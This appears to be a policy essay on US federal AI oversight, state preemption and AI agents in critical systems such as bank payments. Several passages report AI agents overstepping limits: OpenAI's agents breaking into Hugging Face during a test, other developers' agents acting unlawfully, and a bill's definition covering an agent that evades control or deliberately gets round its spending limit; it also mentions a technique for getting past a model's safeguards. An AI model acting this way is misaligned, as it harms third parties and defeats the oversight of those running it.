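In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked Congress to regulate AI without displacing state law. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) describes the group as bipartisan, although nearly all of its members are Democrats.

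Their letter warns that unchecked AI development could threaten the financial system and critical infrastructure. It cites the Hugging Face break-in and reports that Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged unlawful actions by their agents. The attorneys general blame reinforcement learning, which they say leads models to take reckless steps to reach their goals. They asked for:

- Federal oversight of safety tests and standards, led by experts in model safety.
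- A government-led response to incidents, with public findings.
- Safety decisions by experienced people who are free from pressure to maximise profit.
- International cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence.
- A ban on preemption, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

This amounts to a federal floor. The FRONTIER Act would meet part of the last demand, because state attorneys general could receive verifiers' reports and sue developers for penalties. But it would prevent states from adding certain duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of this preemption. The preemption clause would spare Montana's infrastructure law, because states could still regulate companies that use AI. It would also let states make rules for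 their own agencies, as California's failed SB 833 would have done.

Congress has considered much broader preemption. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI systems, with no federal safety rules to replace them. It exempted some laws, including those that treat AI like other technology, but would have threatened state rules for deployers as well as developers. Montana's law would have been at risk because it applies specifically to AI. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The December 2025 executive order revived the effort.

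### Would they reach a bank's payment agent?

Suppose a large national bank builds an agent on a leading AI company's model and lets it send up to $20 million an hour in payments without approval. A bad update then makes the agent misread instructions and pay the wrong companies. None of the main proposals would clearly have required the bank to test the agent or limit its authority beforehand.

| Proposal | New duty for the bank | New duty for the model's developer |
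|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 | None, because finance is not on its list | None for this use |
| Microsoft's blueprint | Safety brakes, if the government listed payment systems | A licence to develop the most capable models |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | None, unless the bank developed a model that needed a licence | A licence |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | None | Federal testing |
| Great American AI Act draft | None | A published safety framework |
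| FRONTIER Act | None | A safety framework, audits and incident reports |
| Senate talks | None reported | A duty of care, and a possible block on release |
| FINRA-style body | Depends on who must join | Depends on its rules |

Under S. 3312, a bank would have faced more scrutiny for using AI to reject a mortgage than for letting AI make $20 million an hour in payments. The bill would have required firms to file transparency reports if they used "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that decide who gets credit, housing or a job. Payments fell into neither this category nor the bill's other one.

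The FRONTIER Act would not treat the bank as a frontier developer, because the bank did not train the model. Nor would the bank be deploying the model by running it for its own payments, because the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else. Adapting the model might complicate the bank's status, since the computing threshold counts later training as well as the original run. Even then, the bank would not have to publish a pre-release report while it kept the model to itself.

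The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk would also leave out many payment failures. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, from a single incident. At $20 million an hour, one bank's agent would need more than 50 hours to misdirect $1 billion. If agents at 100 banks had the same fault, together they would misdirect that much in half an hour. The bill doesn't count falls in share prices, so a stock market crash caused by AI traders could erase $1 trillion in share value without meeting the $1 billion threshold.

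The harm must also result from the model helping with a weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition would cover an agent that deliberately got around its spending limit. Sending money to the wrong company by mistake is not normally theft, so the definition probably would not cover an agent that stayed within its limit but made bad payments all night.

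In an emergency, however, the FRONTIER Act could affect the bank through its supplier. The commerce secretary could restrict a model for "particular purposes or uses", and so could order its developer to stop providing it for payments. If many banks relied on the model, they would all lose it at once. The order would have to include a timetable, which could give banks time to switch to a backup. The secretary would have to consult the new under secretary for AI, but not the Federal Reserve or any other bank regulator.

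The bill might also create doubt about regulators' existing powers. It bars other federal officials from limiting a developer's deployment of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A bank regulator could still order one bank to stop an unsafe practice, since that order would be about the bank's conduct. If regulators told every bank to stop using the same model, its developer might argue that they had in effect restricted its deployment. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating that the bill leaves bank regulators' powers unchanged.

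Adding finance to S. 3312's list of infrastructure would not be enough to cover a bank's payment agent, because the bill also required a significant risk to safety or a violation of constitutional rights, and a wrong payment usually costs money without endangering anyone. The bill would also have had to include serious financial disruption among the harms it covered. Even then, the bank would have assessed its own agent, and no one would have been required to add up the limits at other banks using the same model.

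## Does the argument for federal oversight succeed?

The case for a federal floor is strong in payments, securities markets and the power grid. The case for licensing is weaker and covers only a few uses, and the case for preemption is weakest. The argument has five premises, and each would justify a different federal role if true.

| Premise | What it would support |
|---|---|
| AI failures cross state lines | A federal floor |
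| Firms spend too little on prevention because others bear part of the loss | A federal floor, preferably one that the firms do not write themselves |
| Only a national body can see which firms depend on the same model, and test that model | A duty to report, plus testing by an agency or a self-regulatory organisation |
| When harm is irreversible, approval beforehand works better than liability afterwards | Licensing, or a federal floor that firms must meet before they switch a system on |
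| Sector regulators cannot close the gaps alone | New federal powers, though not necessarily a new regulator |

None of these is a reason to displace state law. Supporters of preemption mostly rely on the separate claim that complying with 50 sets of rules costs too much. A person can accept that claim and still oppose licensing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), an opinion article, praises the idea of a national framework but objects to making developers wait for federal approval.

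### Failures that cross state lines

In the 2003 blackout, New Yorkers lost power because of failures at an Ohio utility that New York could not regulate. Ohio could have set stricter rules, but its residents would have paid for them through their bills, while people elsewhere got much of the benefit. A state in that position will tend to regulate too little.

This reasoning applies to payments and securities trading too, but less to water. If an AI controller adds too much chlorine, it harms one town, and that town's residents can vote out the people responsible. The harm would cross state lines only if many towns had bought the same faulty product.

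Failures also cross national borders, and an American rule would miss those that begin abroad. Some arrangements already reach further. Most Canadian provinces, for instance, enforce NERC's reliability standards. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want international rules but expect agreement to take years, so they want Congress to act first. A federal limit on what American banks let their agents do would help even when the fault came from a foreign supplier, but not if a foreign bank's agent stopped paying American banks.

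### Why firms spend too little on prevention

Suppose a faulty agent would cost its bank $10 million. The fault also has a 10% chance of spreading to each of ten other banks, and each bank it reaches would lose $10 million too. The expected loss to the other banks is 10 × 10% × $10 million = $10 million, which equals the first bank's own loss.

A safeguard that costs $150,000 a year would lower the yearly chance of the fault by one percentage point. It would save the first bank $100,000 a year on average, so that bank has no financial reason to buy it. But it would save the eleven banks a combined $200,000 a year on average, which is more than it costs.

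Nagaraj and Lee extend this idea to a network in which failures can pass through several firms in turn. Each firm chooses how much prevention to do, and each extra step costs more than the last. They find that

firm's own choice = (w × λ₀ / κ) × M

best level for everyone = (w × λ₀ / κ) × z

Here w is what a failure costs a firm, λ₀ is how often failures start, and κ is how expensive prevention is. M measures how much of the risk that starts at a firm falls on that firm, including risk that returns through the network, while z measures how much falls on every firm in total. In the eleven-bank example, M is 1 and z is 2 for the first bank, so it does half as much prevention as it should. The gap is widest for firms that can pass a failure to many others, such as a large payment bank.

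Nagaraj and Lee also simulated 200 firms, each able to pass a failure directly to six others on average. Requiring every firm to reach the best level of prevention cut expected harm by 39%. With the same numbers, the combined cost of failures and prevention falls by only about 14%. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how easily failures would spread between real firms' agents.

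In this model, a firm's best choice is the same whatever other firms do. A voluntary code would therefore achieve nothing, because each firm could agree that everyone should do more and still have no reason to change. This result depends on the strong assumption that the value of a firm's precautions is unaffected by how careful other firms are. If a bank's precautions are worth more when other banks are careful too, a voluntary agreement could help.

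Lawsuits, insurers and concern for reputation also make firms bear some of the harm they cause. Lyons, a scholar at the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, relies on these incentives in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic found that its Mythos model was dangerously good at finding security flaws. Although no law required it, Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared it with selected companies to improve their defences.

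The Mythos example is good evidence that a developer can police itself when its reputation is at stake. A bank whose agent fails alongside ninety-nine others would get much less of the blame. Reputation is also an unreliable incentive for developers. Two months after Lyons wrote, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that staff had let continue after investigating a warning.

The underinvestment result supports a binding minimum that is stricter for better-connected firms. It also suggests caution about letting an industry body write the minimum, because the firms that spend too little would help decide how much they must spend. NERC's advice on protecting power plants from freezing stayed optional for years, partly for this reason.

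### Seeing shared dependencies and testing models

A state regulator can ask the banks it supervises which AI models they use, but it cannot compel answers from banks in other states. A national body could combine answers from across the country. For finance, this may not require a new law, because the Office of Financial Research can already demand data from financial companies. But it has no authority over utilities. If one model ran payment agents at fifty banks and controlled batteries across Texas, no existing agency could require a complete list of its users.

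Testing takes more money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models for the federal government. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that CAISI's $15 million budget should be at least $100 million. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) also doubt CAISI's capacity, and mention a recent period when developers released six models in three months. At that pace, $15 million would cover about $600,000 of work per model if CAISI did nothing else.

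Sexton would make testing mandatory and block models that fail. Some people on the populist right want mandatory testing too. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures aligned with Trump's movement asked the president for it in May.

Licensed private auditors could do some of the work. Sexton warns that they might give approval without proper scrutiny because the AI companies they audit would pay them, and that they would find it harder to get classified information. An industry-funded body like FINRA could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself.

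Lyons's more basic objection is that no test can show an AI model is safe. Unlike a drug, which has fixed chemical properties, a language model can receive an almost endless variety of inputs. If developers can't predict their own models' errors, Lyons argues, a government certificate would give a false sense of security.

This is a good argument against certificates but a poor one against testing, because a test that finds a dangerous flaw is valuable even if passing it proves little. The false sense of security would be most harmful if a utility removed its own limits because it had a federal certificate, since those limits don't depend on predicting the model's behaviour.

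### Approval beforehand or lawsuits afterwards

Lyons would rather let courts deal with harm as it happens. Lawsuits would reveal which models and uses cause injuries, and industry standards would develop from that experience. Another advantage of liability is that a firm usually knows its own system better than a regulator does and can look for the cheapest way to make it safe.

In a 1984 paper, the economist Steven Shavell explained that liability works badly when a firm cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. If a company worth $200 million could cause $2 billion in losses, it risks losing at most a tenth of what others would lose. He added that liability works badly when victims cannot trace the harm to whoever caused it. If a hundred firms' agents all sell at once, an investor will struggle to prove whose sales caused the loss.

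Courts also can't learn from a failure until it happens, and a fault that many firms share might stay hidden for decades. By the time the first case reached a judge, the fault could have affected all of those firms.

Nagaraj and Lee give another reason to act in advance when the danger is deliberate. In their model, an attacker can use routes that firms monitor or routes that firms cannot see. As firms spend more on detection, the share of the attacker's effort that goes into hidden routes rises from 14% to almost 100%. The result assumes that the attacker never gives up and firms cannot learn to watch the hidden routes. In practice, better detection would probably deter some attackers.

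Regulators can act before harm occurs without having an official review and approve each agent. Nagaraj and Lee's examples of prevention include a delay before a payment becomes final and a hard limit on the size of a trade, and regulators could require these of every firm. Irreversible harm is therefore a strong reason for rules that apply before deployment, but only sometimes a reason for licensing.

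Licensing adds the most when a single failure would be intolerable and the systems differ too much for a general rule to cover them, as with nuclear plants. An AI system that controlled a large part of the power grid might qualify, and so might one that settled payments between the biggest banks, but a program that schedules maintenance would not.

### The costs of licensing

A licensing process burdens small companies more than large ones. A $2 million application would take 0.02% of the yearly revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% for a company with $10 million. Lyons points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023, and that this surprised economists less than most people. An established company may sincerely worry about safety and still benefit from rules that keep out competitors.

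This objection is especially serious for critical systems, because licensing could increase the risk it is meant to reduce. With fewer suppliers, more banks and utilities would share each model, so one fault would affect more of them. Popular models also attract attackers. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, an attacker who wants money prefers the shared model once about 36 agents depend on it, and an attacker who wants disruption prefers it once about five do.

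Delay is another problem. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, concedes that developers release models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. Beier and MacCarthy suggest basing licences on independent audits and treating an application as approved if the government does not respond in time, as in the review of large mergers. A deadline would protect developers, but a dangerous model could then be approved because an overworked agency missed it.

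Congress could reduce these costs by licensing particular deployments instead of models. A start-up could sell its software without a license, and a utility would need approval only to let that software control a large plant. Some of the burden would still fall on the start-up, because utilities would prefer products that regulators had already approved.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that the conditions for approving AI models would shift from safety to speech. An official might first ask whether a model refuses to help build cyberweapons, and later ask why its answers contradict government policy. That danger is real for general-purpose chatbots but small for a rule about AI control of payments or valves, which gives officials few chances to influence what a chatbot tells people.

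### The dispute over Anthropic's models

In 2026 the federal government showed that it could block an AI model without a licensing law. In early May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to require reviews of frontier models. On June 2, President Trump signed an order that made reviews voluntary and said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad.

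- On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to keep all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not separate out foreign users on short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.
- On June 26, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, including American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.
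- On June 30, the department lifted the controls. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. The department said it could reimpose the controls.

The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the government acted because it feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Another company had also told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the government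 did not publish evidence that would settle the matter.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown finds some factual support for the concern about foreign militaries, but no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued. In July, a senior Commerce official told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

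A bank that ran its payment agent on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model without warning that Friday evening, as would every other bank using it. Anthropic's older models still worked, so a well-prepared bank could have switched to one. Even so, a federal order had created a common shock, one of the main dangers that federal oversight is meant to prevent.

People with differing political views criticized the shutdown. Beier and MacCarthy call the government's power a "kill switch" and argue that a new AI law will achieve little if officials can bypass it through export controls. They want Congress to hold export orders to the same standards as the rest of AI regulation.

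Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes an approval system like the one for drugs but considers the informal version worse in some ways. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) argues that a regulator set up by Congress would have to give technical reasons in public and allow appeals.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar complaint from the centre-left. It acknowledges that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but calls for disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the restriction. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

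These critics disagree about whether developers should need approval, but all of them want Congress to define the government's power. The dispute is therefore a better argument against federal power that Congress hasn't defined than against federal oversight in general. It also weakens the case for licensing, because it shows how quickly, and on how little public evidence, officials might use a power to block models.

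A new law would not automatically remove the president's existing powers. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys statutes that a president might use, including export controls, emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. It concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, and that presidents should not normally create such systems alone. Unless Congress limits the older powers, a president could still use them against a developer that had won approval under a new law.

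### One rule, one mistake

A national regulator can also make an ordinary technical mistake that affects the whole country. Germany's old 50.2 Hz rule, which required small solar installations to disconnect when the grid reached that frequency, was one such mistake. Different rules in different regions would have spread the disconnections out.

A federal AI rule could repeat this error if it required a particular design or approved only a few models. A safer rule would limit the result and let companies find different ways to comply. For example, it could cap how much power one software fault can remove from the grid. A mistaken cap could still do harm everywhere, so regulators would need a quick way to change it.

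### Sector regulators with more power

A new AI regulator would have to learn what bank examiners already know about payments and what water regulators already know about chlorine. Harker's argument that bank examiners already have the tools they need is fairly convincing for a single bank, since examiners can order it to stop an unsafe practice.

The EPA has less power over water systems, and NERC may have none over companies that control thousands of small batteries. But Congress could fix these gaps by giving both regulators more authority, without creating a new agency.

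Shared suppliers and links between sectors are harder to handle this way. Financial regulators in several countries have powers over companies that supply many banks, but Nagaraj and Lee report that none has yet used them to oversee an AI developer as a critical supplier. They argue that a widely used model would meet the usual tests for that status, because many firms rely on it for important work and could not easily replace it.

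Nagaraj and Lee also want regulators to cap how many firms depend on one model, or to charge firms more as that dependence grows, much as the largest banks must hold extra capital. A charge would make firms consider the risk they add for others. It could also push some firms towards worse models, so a regulator would need to know how much safer the popular model was before setting the charge.

The premise that sector regulators cannot close the gaps alone is therefore true, but it supports only a modest reform. A small joint body could collect data from every sector, test widely used models and run exercises that simulate suddenly losing one of those models. Bank regulators could still write the rules for payments, and utility regulators could still write the rules for equipment such as valves.

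### Defining "critical" and "AI"

Any federal law would have to define what it covers, and earlier definitions have had odd results. Montana's law probably exempts a chatbot that advises a control room, and S. 3312 left out finance. Beier and MacCarthy object to thresholds based on computing power because these measure a model's size rather than its risk.

They also object to separate rules for developers and deployers, since companies such as OpenAI and Google are both. They would instead regulate whoever provides an AI model to the public. That would work for chatbots but miss much of the danger in critical systems, because a bank that lets an agent send payments, or a utility that lets one operate breakers, does not provide a model to anyone.

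Congress could define systems by what they can do, without using the word "AI". A rule might cover any software that can send more than $20 million an hour, or switch more than 500 megawatts, without a person's approval. The SEC's Market Access Rule already works somewhat like this.

Such thresholds would create their own problems. A bank could run ten agents with limits of $19 million each, so the rule would have to add together the limits of systems that could fail for the same reason. The rule would also cover older automation that has worked safely for decades, and regulators would have to decide whether a long record could replace new tests. These are ordinary drafting problems that make the law harder to write but not unworkable.

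### Removing state law too early

In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed broad preemption, urging Congress not to ban state AI laws, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). They argued that states must be able to respond quickly to new dangers.

Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser, a Democrat, is more open to national rules. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he acknowledges that state laws could become a costly "patchwork quilt". He would accept preemption in most areas if Congress first passed strong protections and let state attorneys general enforce them. Until then, he considers broad preemption a mistake.

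The order in which state rules end and federal rules begin matters because federal rules take a long time to take effect. The first mandatory grid standards took effect almost two years after Congress required them, and brokers began reporting to the SEC's database of trading orders eight years after the SEC adopted the rule requiring it. If Congress cancelled state rules on the day it passed a similar law for AI, companies might have no rule to follow for just as long.

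Conflicting state laws are also a weaker argument for federal oversight here than for AI in general. Few states regulate AI that controls infrastructure, and many water and power companies operate in only one state. The argument would be stronger for a company that runs batteries in thirty states, since it might have to set different limits on the same software in each state.

Congress could answer that complaint without leaving a regulatory gap by letting each state rule stand until a federal rule on the same subject takes effect, and then displacing only the state requirements that conflict with it. Any compromise might still be hard to pass. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.
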